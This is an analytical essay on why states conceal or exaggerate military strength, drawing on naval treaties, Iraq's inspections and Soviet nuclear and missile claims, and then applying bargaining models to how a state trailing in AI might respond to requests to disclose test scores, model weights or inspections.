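The British evidence is unusually direct because officials wrote these papers for their own Cabinet during the talks. But a navy that wants a bigger budget has a reason to stress its shortages, and the papers do not rule out other causes of failure. France wanted inspections to help keep Germany weaker, which Germany had no reason to want, so the powers might have failed to agree on force levels even if inspections had revealed only those levels. The contrast between ships and aircraft supports Coe and Vaynman's argument better than any single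 quotation, because the same governments negotiated over both in the same years. The naval treaties reduced spending on large warships for more than a decade, while states continued to arm in other ways.

### Iraq's obstruction of inspectors

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions that stopped most of its trade. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 made Iraq's right to export oil depend on giving up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq then spent years obstructing the inspectors whose job was to confirm this, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

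The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for weapons of mass destruction after the invasion. Its report *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) found that Iraq had lost almost all of its capability by the end of 1991 and that Saddam Hussein hoped to rebuild it once sanctions ended, though according to RFE/RL the searchers found no formal plan for doing so. Coe and Vaynman date the suspension of Iraq's weapons programmes to 1996 at the latest. If Iraq had proved that it had disarmed, it might have escaped both the sanctions and the war.

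### Fear of being overthrown

Coe and Vaynman, using evidence gathered by the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam feared what else the inspectors would learn. The United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents at the time. The CIA had placed agents in inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

The sites that inspectors most needed to see also protected Saddam. He lived in palaces large enough to hide serious weapons work. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him, so inspectors could not question its staff or search its buildings without learning how to reach him.

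In captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost every visit Iraq obstructed was to a site that raised this concern. If Iraq had mainly wanted to leave its disarmament in doubt, it could just as easily have blocked visits to factories and laboratories, which would have counted against the theory.

The pattern is less useful for telling fear of a coup from an attempt to hide weapons. One office handled both concealment and Saddam's safety, so a government with forbidden weapons would have denied access to many of the same places. American officials misread the obstruction, but their conclusion was not absurd. Before 1991 Iraq had come very close to a nuclear weapon without the United States realizing how close, and it went on hiding most of its biological programme for years. In 1997, 1999 and 2002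 American intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq was still pursuing weapons, almost entirely because they presumed that a country so skilled at concealment would leave little evidence.

Coe and Vaynman believe that sufficiently intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, and they point out that the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost. But by then the regime had fallen, so inspections could no longer endanger it. They also claim that Iraq would have accepted any search the UN asked for if inspectors could have learned nothing else useful to its enemies. This claim is too strong, because a leader who hoped to rebuild his weapons later would not want permanent inspections. The Iraq Survey Group recorded that Iraq refused long-term monitoring until November 1993, partly because it equated the inspectors' presence with continued sanctions.

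### Keeping Iran in doubt

Saddam's captured associates and his own statements suggest a different motive. *Regime Strategic Intent* names Iran as the main reason he valued such weapons. He believed that chemical weapons had halted Iranian offensives in the 1980–1988 war, and that fear of his arsenal had kept the Americans and their allies out of Baghdad in 1991. According to his cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid, he wanted to avoid looking weak and did not reveal that he was deceiving the world. Saddam compared the inspections to a blow on a warrior's wrist, which can disable even a strong arm. He thought Iran would hesitate as long as the UN could not say for certain whether Iraq had the weapons.

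In testimony quoted by the Acronym Institute, Charles Duelfer, who led the Iraq Survey Group, said that Saddam explained he had been deliberately ambiguous about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to deter Iran. Until late 2002 many senior Iraqi officers did not know whether the country had such weapons, so an Iranian spy among them could not have found out either. This is the strategic ambiguity in Baliga and Sjöström's model, where doubt about its weapons gives an unarmed state some protection.

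The same report contains evidence against this explanation. Between 1991 and 2003 no Iraqi decision-maker described Iran as an immediate threat. From 1998 onwards Iraqi leaders thought that Iran's army was poorly prepared, that they would see an invasion coming, and that other countries would probably stop it. Saddam never discussed deception as a policy with his subordinates. Much of the testimony came from prisoners who had spent years obstructing the UN and feared prosecution, and defending the country against Iran may have seemed to them a respectable motive to give.

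Coe and Vaynman think that investigators mistook Saddam's fear of his domestic enemies for a wish to deter Iran. The recordings and the choice of blocked sites support their explanation of the obstruction better than they support deterrence. Concern about Iran may still explain why Saddam did little to dispel the doubt the obstruction created. He could have had both motives, and the evidence does not show how much each mattered.

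### The price of admitting earlier lies

Braut-Hegghammer (2020) gives a third explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma*. Iraq's leaders had to decide how much to reveal when further revelations made an end to sanctions unlikely and continued denial kept them in place. They also had trouble getting subordinates to carry out their decisions. The dilemma over disclosure was evident in 1995, when Saddam's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Iraq then acknowledged an offensive biological weapons programme it had long concealed, which proved that its earlier declarations had been false.

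Models of disclosure mostly leave out how past lies affect credibility. In Grossman's model, the seller cannot lie, so buyers can believe whatever he shows them. Iraq had lied, and each new document it produced made others wonder what else it was holding back. Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that inspectors had largely disarmed Iraq by the end, but that nobody outside the country was convinced. He added that Saddam had risked little by blocking inspectors for an hour or two, since the worst he expected was more sanctions and very limited military strikes.

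Saddam also misjudged what Washington knew. According to The Foreign Service Journal, he knew the true state of his programmes and felt that the Americans must too. If so, he may have thought he could keep Iran guessing without alarming the United States. By late 2002 he had also persuaded himself that the Americans would not invade, because they feared casualties and already had the military presence they wanted in the region. The Independent, citing the survey group's findings, reported that he grasped the effect of the attacks of 11 September 2001 only after President Bush called Iraq part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. By the time he let the inspectors return, American forces were already gathering around him.

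Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war helps explain how those attacks could make the leading state more willing to strike even though they revealed nothing about Iraq. In the earlier example, an armed rival would leave the leading state with 50 dollars, and it would strike only if it thought the chance of a secret project was above 50 percent. If it came to believe that an armed rival would leave it with only 30 dollars, it would strike at any chance above 30 percent.

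### Lake's criticism of the bargaining account

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, argued that bargaining models only partly explain the Iraq War. He agreed that each side was responding to the other and that Iraq had a real commitment problem, but he thought two factors outside the theory prevented a solution. The Bush administration already believed that Saddam was uniquely evil, and Saddam could not send one accurate message to several audiences at once. Lake did not consider private information an important obstacle, because he thought each government had formed beliefs that supported its own plans and would have misread the other even with better evidence.

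He also faulted the models for ignoring domestic interest groups and the cost of governing a country after defeating it. In the preventive war example, the leading state ends up with 65 dollars if it strikes and 50 if it lets its rival arm. If occupation reduced the 65 to 45, the state would do better to let its rival arm. A government that ignores the cost of occupation can therefore start a war that leaves it worse off. Lake concluded that the field needed a new behavioural theory of war, though he did not abandon the older one. *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) still describes war as a failure of bargaining.

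Debs and Monteiro replied that the war can be explained without irrationality. In *What Caused the Iraq War?*, they traced the war to Iraq's inability to prove that it would not build a nuclear weapon undetected. Even a perfect inventory of Iraq's weapons in 2002 would not have settled that doubt about the future. On this point they are closer to Lake than the dispute suggests, because a state that cannot prove what it will do later has a commitment problem as well as an information problem.

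They disagree more sharply about American beliefs. Debs and Monteiro's model requires a leading state that is unsure whether its rival is arming, but much of what officials in Washington said implies that they were certain Iraq was. If so, they were mistaken, and the model does not explain how they became so certain on so little evidence. It explains why a state might rationally attack on a suspicion that could be wrong.

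Butt (2019) doubts the premise of both accounts, that the weapons mattered to the administration's decision to invade. The administration's public case rested mainly on the weapons, but that does not show this. He also finds the preventive war theory inconsistent with the run-up to the invasion, especially in its assumptions about uncertainty. If he is right, full and early disclosure by Iraq would have made the war harder to justify in public but would not have removed the administration's reasons for it.

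## The Soviet Union as the weaker nuclear power, 1946 to 1961

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up in return for inspection. Over the next fifteen years Western governments repeatedly asked the Soviet Union to open its mines, factories and bases, and it refused each time. Soviet leaders also hid one weapon they had and boasted of others they lacked. Because one government made all these choices, it is easier to see which came from weakness and which it would probably have made anyway.

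### The Baruch Plan and the order of its steps

Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to presidents, presented the American offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity and license and inspect the rest. One of its first tasks would be to survey the world's thorium and uranium, the latter being the Soviet bomb programme's most serious shortage.

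The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its production methods only once the control system was working and punishments were in place. No great power could veto a punishment. Until governments ratified the treaty, the United States would release only the information that other delegates needed to understand the plan.

Baruch wanted to remove the veto because a government could seize one of the atomic plants that the plan would spread around the world. He thought that government might then have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, while a country starting from scratch might need several years.

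Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons. They would then destroy all stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from the time in Papers Past. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, objected that this plan banned the weapons without simultaneous inspection or sanctions. He pointed out that thirty countries had signed a protocol against gas and bacterial weapons in 1925, yet the major powers still held large stocks in the recent war.

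Each government asked the other to give up its main advantage first. Suppose the two sides are dividing the usual 100 dollars, and a completed exchange would leave their shares unchanged but save each side 10 dollars on weapons. Their positions might look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Stage | United States gets | Soviet Union gets |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 60 | 40 |
| Inspectors admitted, American bombs still in place | 75 | 25 |
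| American bombs destroyed, no inspectors admitted | 40 | 60 |
| Exchange complete | 70 | 50 |

Both sides prefer the completed exchange to no agreement. But if inspection comes first, the United States gets 75 dollars by stopping there and only 70 by completing the exchange. If disarmament comes first, the Soviet Union gets 60 dollars by stopping there and only 50 by completing it. Neither order works unless something holds the second mover to its promise. Baruch proposed to proceed in stages and give up American control gradually, but he left the stages to be set in a later charter.

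The governments' own explanations are largely consistent with this account. Los Alamos National Laboratory recounts that President Truman refused to give up the bomb without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build one. According to OSTI's *International Control*, a US Department of Energy history, American officials also feared the Soviet army in Europe because the United States was rapidly sending its own soldiers home.

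Stalin's files suggest that he cared more about how his refusal looked than about reaching an agreement. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes a letter of 12 October 1946 in which Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientist advising the Soviet delegation, warned that the Soviet position was weak because the country appeared to oppose verification altogether. About two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested proposing special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed.

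Skobeltsyn had recognized that others might take silence as an admission, the inference that drives unravelling. The Soviets responded by endorsing inspection in general while keeping a veto over how it would work. This endorsement was not a credible signal of good faith, since a government that meant to cheat could have made it just as easily. According to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko had already said in August that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

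At the end of December the commission approved the principles of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from taking effect. An American chronology posted by ICAAD, an advocacy group, records that the Soviet position stayed essentially the same in later years. In 1948 Soviet diplomats received a directive stating that quotas on atomic production were useless unless a ban came first. In November 1951 the Western powers proposed that all states disclose their forces in stages and let others verify them, and Moscow rejected the proposal within weeks.

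A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. If he was right, the talks were mostly a contest for public opinion, and the two proposals show which terms each side was willing to reject in public.

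### The claims of 1947 and 1949

On 6 November 1947 Molotov told an audience in Moscow that American expansionists were relying on an atomic secret that, in the American embassy's translation, "has long ceased to exist". In the version in Time's *To Shake in Our Shoes*, the bomb had "long since ceased to be a secret". Molotov did not claim in either version that the Soviet Union had a bomb, and it did not have one for almost two more years.

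People interpreted Molotov's remark differently. The American ambassador reported it as a boast that the Soviet Union possessed the secret (Smith, 1947, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*). *Time* magazine thought Molotov had said no more than American scientists had been saying for two years. When reporters asked Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief Soviet delegate at the United Nations, whether the remark meant that Russia had a bomb, he grinned and said, "Probably so."

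Molotov's remark seems to have changed few minds. One diplomat compared the secret to a wristwatch, which a person can own without being able to make another. *Little Effect Made* (1947), a press dispatch in the Otago Daily Times, reported that most Americans already believed there was no secret but thought only their own country had the factories. Later that month a British member of parliament cited newspaper reports of a Soviet test in June, a rumour that went further than Molotov had. The minister who replied would not comment on whether the reports were true. The Soviet government benefited from any doubt such stories created without having to tell a lie that others could check.

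The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, in Kazakhstan, and said nothing about it. *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* (Burr, 2009) describes how American aircraft and laboratories detected the explosion. That July, American intelligence had given mid-1950 as the earliest likely date for a first Soviet test and mid-1953 as the most probable one. Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

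TASS, the Soviet news agency, replied two days later with a statement quoted at length in the New Zealand Press Association's *Grave Doubts Held*. TASS neither confirmed nor denied a test. It said the Soviet Union was building power stations, mines, canals and roads, which required large-scale blasting "with the latest technical means", and that this might have attracted attention abroad. It added that the Soviet Union had discovered the secret of the atomic weapon by 1947.

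According to the press association, the Russian and English texts differed in tense. The Russian read that Molotov's remark "meant" that the Soviet Union "has this weapon in its possession", while the English read "had this weapon at its disposal". Reporters took the English to mean that the country had an actual bomb in 1947 and thought the Russian left this open. But a Russian present tense after a past verb such as "meant" usually refers to the same past moment, so the English may simply be a correct translation. Vyshinsky made the claim explicit in October, when he told a press conference that the Soviet Union had had atomic weapons since 1947.

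The claimed date of 1947 was two years too early, and American officials had good reason to disbelieve it. They pointed out that the Soviet Union could hardly have had a bomb without testing it, and that American instruments would have detected an earlier explosion. The CIA's digest of foreign broadcasts, *Foreign Radio Reactions to the President's Statement About an Atomic Explosion*, found that the few commentators who discussed the date rejected it.

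The Soviet Union hid its test and then exaggerated how long it had been armed. The silence is harder to explain, since a state that has finished a weapon usually gains by showing it. But one tested device could not yet deter anyone, and Debs and Monteiro's reasoning about secret projects still applied while the Soviet arsenal was small. Exposure could also prompt the United States to build more weapons, and Truman did approve more bomb production that autumn and order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

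This reason for silence disappeared once Truman had made the test public. An early date suggested a larger stockpile and made Molotov's 1947 remark look like a fact instead of a bluff. Diplomats in Washington thought the aim was to strengthen the Soviet bargaining position. Moscow radio claimed that the statement had ended the "atomic blackmail" of Truman and Churchill (The Press, *Soviet Possession of Atom Bomb*, 1949).

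### Open Skies

At the Geneva summit of July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air, a plan that became known as Open Skies. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, was polite about it in the meeting, but Nikita Khrushchev, the party leader, told Eisenhower afterwards that it was nothing more than a spying scheme. In August Bulganin gave the Supreme Soviet more diplomatic reasons for doubting it. He said that both countries were so large that they could hide whatever they liked, and that the plan left out forces stationed in allied countries.

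Khrushchev gave a franker account in the memoirs he dictated after he lost power. He recalled that the Soviet Union could not let foreign inspectors travel all over the country, because they would have discovered how weak it was, which might have encouraged an attack. He meant inspectors on the ground, but aircraft with cameras would have posed the same problem. Khrushchev made the decision himself, and the motive he describes is that of the weakest type in the three-type bargain. But he was recalling it years later and had some reason to present his secrecy as prudence.

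Khrushchev's two reasons for rejecting Open Skies are compatible. Photographs of Soviet airfields would have given the Americans a list of targets, and they would also have shown how few bombers were there. By the usual account, in the same month that Open Skies was proposed, the Soviet air force flew the same heavy bombers past foreign observers more than once at an air show near Moscow. This helped persuade the Americans that they were falling behind, and Open Skies would have exposed the trick.

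The exchange was also less equal than it looked. Anyone could buy American maps, trade journals and aerial photographs, so Soviet planners would have learned little, while American planners would have seen most of the Soviet Union for the first time. Even a strong government might refuse such a trade. The refusal did not keep the country closed for long, because American U-2 spy planes began photographing Soviet territory in July 1956.

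### Boasts about missiles

Soviet leaders had already learned that other governments might believe in missiles they had not seen. In November 1956, during the Suez crisis, Bulganin sent Britain a letter that hinted at rocket attack. The Soviet missile then in service could not reach England from Soviet territory, and the longer-range missile that could reach it had not yet flown. An RAF intelligence officer later said that the threat nevertheless led Britain to recall two of its four squadrons from Cyprus and Crete.

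In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on the same kind of rocket. These successes were real and easy to verify, which made the claims that followed more believable. In November 1959 Khrushchev said that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year, but he did not say how far they could fly. He also boasted that his factories were producing missiles like sausages. His son Sergei, a rocket engineer, recalled asking his father how he could say this when the country had only two or three. Khrushchev answered that the important thing was for the Americans to believe it.

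Many Americans believed it. Kennedy (1958), in *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*, warned of a "missile-lag period" and expected the most critical years to be 1960 to 1964. He accepted that the United States would still be able to devastate the Soviet Union, but he feared that, because Americans would not strike first, a Soviet attack could destroy much of that ability.

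National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA has since declassified, show how far official forecasts moved.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | About 500 possible by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | By mid-1961: 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Later historians' count for 1961 | 4 launchers in regular service |

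The August 1960 estimates were wrong by different amounts, depending on who made them. The Air Force, which would receive many of the new American missiles, gave the highest number. According to a summary in Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (1986), Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense under Kennedy, said the missile gap had been based on estimates of Soviet goals and plans instead of actual capabilities. Analysts knew what Soviet factories could build and assumed that they were building it. But the first Soviet intercontinental missile was enormous and took hours to fuel, and Khrushchev chose to wait for a better one.

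The forecasts fell because American intelligence improved. Satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, a few months after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and ended U-2 flights over its territory. By September 1961 analysts had seen enough of the country to rule out a large hidden force.

The boasts won Khrushchev some attention but few concessions. In November 1958 he demanded that Western troops leave West Berlin within six months, and they were still there when he fell from power. His claims also strengthened the case for a larger American force. Kennedy sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, at about the time his officials were learning that the missile gap did not exist. The United States could respond to Soviet exaggeration by building more weapons as well as by making concessions.

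### Gilpatric's speech

Gilpatric told an interviewer for the Boston broadcaster WGBH that he and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, concluded in February or March 1961 that the missile gap was "a hundred and 80 degrees off". The United States was ahead in numbers, megatonnage, reliability and accuracy. McNamara told reporters this at an informal meeting, which embarrassed the White House and made news for about three days. Over the following months, officials began to publicize the American lead more deliberately.

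Gilpatric gave the fullest statement on 21 October 1961, to a meeting of businessmen in Hot Springs, Virginia. According to Time's *Our Real Strength*, both the State Department and Kennedy approved the text. He said the American forces that survived a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as destructive as everything the Soviet Union could launch in it. He also said the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that the United States had to take the Kremlin's boasts at face value. He did not say how many missiles the Soviet Union had or how the Americans had counted them.

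In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), Gilpatric explained that one purpose of his speech was to influence the Soviet Union over access to Berlin. In August the East German government had begun building the Berlin Wall, and Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a treaty that would let East Germany control the routes into West Berlin.

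A bluff is dangerous to both sides when the bluffer does not know it has been discovered. In the three-type bargain, a leading state that believes its rival is the strongest type expects only 30 dollars from a war, so it would concede up to 70 to avoid one. If it knows that the rival is the weakest type, it expects 60 and would concede at most 40. A weak state that demands 50, thinking that its bluff still works, would then provoke a war. The United States reduced the risk of such a mistake by telling the Soviet Union what it knew. It could have done this privately, but it also wanted its allies to hear.

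### What exposure did

Bargaining models predict that a state will face larger demands once its weakness is exposed. The United States made no new demands over Berlin after the speech. It wanted to keep its existing position there, while the Soviet Union wanted change, so the Soviet loss from exposure should appear as demands that Khrushchev gave up.

Khrushchev did give up an important demand before Gilpatric spoke. On 17 October he told a party congress that he would no longer insist on signing the German treaty by the end of the year. McNamara's remarks in February may have warned him that the bluff was failing, or the Wall may have solved his most urgent problem by stopping the flight of East Germans to the West. Gilpatric's speech came too late to have caused the concession, but it is uncertain whether American knowledge of Soviet weakness contributed to it.

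The Soviet Union reacted defiantly in public. Two days after the speech, the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, accused Gilpatric of threatening the Soviet Union with force. On 30 October the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb in history. Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech, so it was not a response to Gilpatric. The test demonstrated a kind of strength that could not be disproved by satellite photographs, but it did not reduce the shortage of missiles.

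Historians disagree about how much the exposure of Khrushchev's bluff contributed to the Soviet decision in May 1962 to put medium-range missiles in Cuba. Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, analysts of Soviet policy writing in the 1960s, argued that the collapse of the bluff left Khrushchev looking for a quick and cheap remedy. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, but it had many medium-range missiles that could reach it from Cuba.

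Khrushchev maintained that he had mainly wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded in April 1961. He also said in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened out the balance of power. Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who used Soviet archives for *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), argued that the defence of Cuba and the fear of losing it were major reasons for the decision. Some American officials thought similarly at the time. On 17 October 1962, John McCone, the director of the CIA, listed the Soviet Union's purposes, starting with what the missiles would provide for Cuba.

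Others link the deployment to Berlin. In another part of WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, Gilpatric considered it an important tactical step that would complicate American dealings with NATO and in the Berlin crisis, but not a major strategic move.

Notes of the Soviet leadership's meeting on 21 May 1962, which discussed help for Cuba, support more than one of these readings. The plan was to move the missiles secretly and announce them later, and the notes include a description of this as an offensive policy. A garrison of Soviet troops could have deterred an invasion with less risk, which suggests that the aim was not only to defend Cuba. But Soviet leaders may have thought a threat to American cities would be a surer deterrent. The exposure of Soviet weakness in Gilpatric's speech probably made the missiles more attractive, but the decision came seven months later, and the record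 does not show that the Soviets would otherwise have kept the missiles at home.

The plan to hide the missiles until they were ready is the closest match in the Soviet record to Debs and Monteiro's account of a secret project. The Americans discovered the missiles in October, before the sites were complete, and demanded their removal.

### Secrecy that outlasted weakness

If the Soviet Union refused inspectors because it was weak, it should have become more willing to accept them as it caught up. Some foreign commentators expected this as early as 1949. By the 1970s the two superpowers were roughly equal in nuclear strength, yet the Soviet Union still refused inspections of its missile sites, and the agreements of that decade relied on satellites for verification. It did not accept intrusive inspections until 1987.

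The transparency–security trade-off can explain part of this, because even equally strong rivals have reasons not to show each other their bases. In a 1951 report cited by Coe and Vaynman, the CIA concluded that more thorough inspections would let the Soviet Union hide less but would also expose more American secrets, and it recommended limits on inspection to protect those secrets. In the early 1980s, Washington proposed inspections of missile sites at any time and in any place, then decided that it could not accept such visits itself.

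The Soviet military's own interests explain another part of the secrecy. Coe and Vaynman draw on memoirs and Politburo records to argue that by the mid-1980s the political leaders no longer believed their generals' objections and had come to think that the secrecy hid waste and incompetence more than it protected the country. An organization that gains from secrecy will defend it whether the state is weak or strong. A dictatorship that hides accidents, prison camps and food shortages from its own citizens will do the same.

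Domestic audiences also help explain the boasts. Time magazine thought Molotov had meant his 1947 remark for a domestic audience, and the American embassy judged that Soviet articles about the speech were meant to inspire pride and confidence in Soviet readers. When TASS made its claim in 1949, crowds gathered around loudspeakers in Moscow squares and listened with obvious delight. The Soviet government had told its people that capitalism was doomed, so whatever it wanted Washington to think, it could hardly tell them that it was years behind in the most important weapon of the age.

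Distrust is harder to separate from bargaining, because the two can lead to the same choices. Stalin believed Truman would never give up the bomb, partly because of his convictions about capitalist states and partly because he reasonably inferred it from a plan under which the Americans would disarm last. But distrust alone would not lead a government to overstate its missiles, so Khrushchev's boasts, and his explanation to his son, fit the bargaining account much better than Stalin's refusals do.

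## What the models predict when a trailing state is asked to disclose its AI capability

A state that trails in AI may face requests to reveal its strength, as the Soviet Union did after 1946. The leading state can ask it to say what its systems can do, prove it with test results, hand over the systems, or admit inspectors. Game theorists built the bargaining models around armies, plans of attack and nuclear weapons. The models also give fairly definite predictions for AI, but only if their assumptions still hold.

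### Predictions for each kind of request

If the leader asks only for a statement, every trailing state should say much the same thing. A state whose developers are two years behind can claim to be six months behind as easily as one that really is, so each state makes whichever claim brings it the best terms. They will all claim to be close behind if the leader can respond only by conceding more, and far behind if it may respond with export controls.

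If a trailing state can prove its strength without helping the leading state prepare, the models predict unravelling, as long as the leading state knows that the trailing state has evidence to show. If the proof helps the leading state prepare, fewer types disclose, and if it helps enough, all of them can stay silent.

The leading state may also ask whether its rival has a specific dangerous capability, such as a system that can break into military networks. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, either answer is risky, so armed and unarmed states both avoid answering. A state still building such a system is in the position Debs and Monteiro describe, so it understates its progress until the system is ready.

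A trailing state asked to admit inspectors may refuse because they would also learn things they were not sent to check. Or it may accept them on conditions that limit what the leading state gains, such as equal access to the leading state's own sites, a short list of things inspectors can see, or a third party that reports only whether the trailing state has complied.

| Request | Predicted response | Assumption | What would refute it |
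|---|---|---|---|
| An unverified statement | Strong and weak states say much the same | Talk is free and nobody can check it | Statements follow true strength, and leaders change their terms because of them |
| Proof that is harmless to give | Better-placed states disclose, and silence marks the rest as weak | The leader knows that its rival has evidence to show | Strong states withhold such proof, or leaders treat silent states no worse |
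| Proof that helps the leader | All types stay silent | Disclosure would cost even the strongest type more than it gained | A strong state hands over the proof and gains nothing from doing so elsewhere |
| Whether it has one dangerous capability | It neither confirms nor denies | Either answer would invite pressure | States without the capability readily prove that they lack it |
| Progress on an unfinished project | A fast-rising state understates it | The leader could still stop the project but cannot easily see it | Records later show that the state reported its progress accurately or exaggerated it |
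| Inspection | It refuses, or asks for reciprocity, narrow scope or a third party | Inspectors learn things that would help the leader in a conflict | It admits inspectors to its most sensitive sites without conditions |
| Any proof, before the leader has committed itself to terms | It withholds even cheap proof | The leader cannot bind itself to pay for what it learns | States disclose first and regularly get better terms afterwards |

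A single case will rarely show which model is right, because several models predict silence. A state that withholds its test results may be weak, may fear helping the leader, or may be protecting an unfinished project. A better test would compare one state's responses to different requests made at about the same time. If it publishes test results but withholds its systems, the difference probably comes from how much each disclosure would hurt it, because its strength is the same in both cases.

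### Test scores and model weights

In the three-type bargain, much depends on what the leader asks for. Suppose the leader thinks the trailing state's developers are equally likely to have nearly caught up, to be some way behind, or to be far behind. As before, the state would settle for 50, 35 or 20 of the 100 dollars, respectively, if the leader knew the truth, and for 35 if nobody disclosed anything.

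The leader could ask for evaluation scores, which are results from standard tests of a model's abilities. Scores reveal a little, such as which skills the developers focused on, so suppose that sharing them lowers the trailing state's chance of winning a conflict by 5 percentage points. The leader could instead ask for the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, or for the methods that produced them. Anyone with the weights can run the model, copy it and search it for weaknesses, so suppose that this disclosure lowers the chance by 20 points. Each point lost reduces the settlement by a dollar.

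| Trailing state's true position | Worth of showing scores | Worth of handing over weights | Outcome if the leader asks for scores | Outcome if the leader asks for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly caught up | 45 | 30 | Discloses and gets 45 | Stays silent and gets 35 |
| Some way behind | 30 | 15 | Discloses and gets 30 | Stays silent and gets 35 |
| Far behind | 15 | 0 | Stays silent and gets 20 | Stays silent and gets 35 |

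With a loss of only 5 points, disclosure unravels as it did earlier, until only the weakest type stays silent. The request costs the weakest type 15 dollars, even though that type shows the leader nothing. It costs the middle type 5 dollars, because that type discloses only to avoid looking even weaker.

A government that does not yet know how its developers will do can expect about 32 dollars on average if the leader asks for scores and 35 if nobody ever discloses, so it would prefer to commit to silence in advance. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) contains a similar example, in which an AI system knows whether a defender is strong or weak and can prove it to an attacker. If the defender is strong, the AI has good reason to prove it, because the attacker will then stay away. Silence therefore reveals that the defender is weak. The defender could avoid this only if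 the AI committed to silence before learning the defender's strength.

A government could get a similar effect by forbidding all its developers to publish scores, whatever the results. If it suppressed only the embarrassing results, the leading state could infer weakness from the missing scores as easily as it does from silence. A blanket ban is therefore weak evidence about a state's strength, especially if the ban is older than the models it covers.

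The request for weights fails, since even the strongest type would get only 30 dollars for them. This result assumes that the leader does not take silence as a sign of weakness. If the leader decided that a silent rival could not be the strongest type and offered only 27.50 dollars, the strongest type would refuse. It could then get 30 dollars either by handing over its weights or by fighting, and it would rather fight if the weights were worth any more than 20 points to the leader. A leader that demands the most sensitive evidence and penalizes silence can therefore provoke the strongest rival into fighting without learning anything.

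Nobody has measured the real losses, so the 5 and the 20 are only illustrations. If the tests revealed much more, the middle type would also stay silent, and the prediction about scores would change.

### When the trailing state must open first

In these examples the leader splits the savings from peace evenly with a rival that has proved its strength. Suppose instead the leader sees the scores first and then makes a final offer. It will offer each type only its war payoff, which disclosure has already reduced. The strongest type gets 25 dollars, the middle type 10 and the weakest nothing. A rival that discloses nothing gets 30 dollars, because the leader does not want to risk a war with the strongest type. So no type discloses, even though showing the scores costs little.

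The trailing state would lose less in an exchange. If the leader showed its scores at the same time, and each side learned as much as it gave away, the losses would cancel out and the types would settle for 50, 35 and 20, though the weakest type would still be exposed. The losses from swapping weights would rarely cancel out, because the leader has better weights and so gives away more. The models therefore predict that the trailing state will ask for reciprocity and that the leader will resist it most where its advantage is largest.

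Mark Daley, an AI specialist at Canada's Western University, makes a similar point in *Proving the Negative* (2026) about agreements to warn each other of large training runs. He argues that such warnings appeal to both sides when neither expects a temporary lead to last. If a large lead would bring a lasting advantage, a trailing state may still welcome them, but the leader has no incentive to take part. NIPP (2026), a defence policy institute near Washington, already sees restraint this way, arguing that China knows it is behind in foundation models and in the hardware to run them, and gains if everyone else slows down. NIPP's argument is advocacy, but its reasoning follows from the models. A trailing state would ask for reciprocity whether or not it meant to keep its word, so the request is weak evidence of its intentions.

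The leader could also offer the trailing state benefits that are hard to take back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by breaking it.

### Where the comparison with war is weak

These predictions assume that a state knows its own strength, which may not be true with AI. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before its developer trains it, and that benchmarks often miss important ones. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to discover its strength in private before its rival makes a final offer.

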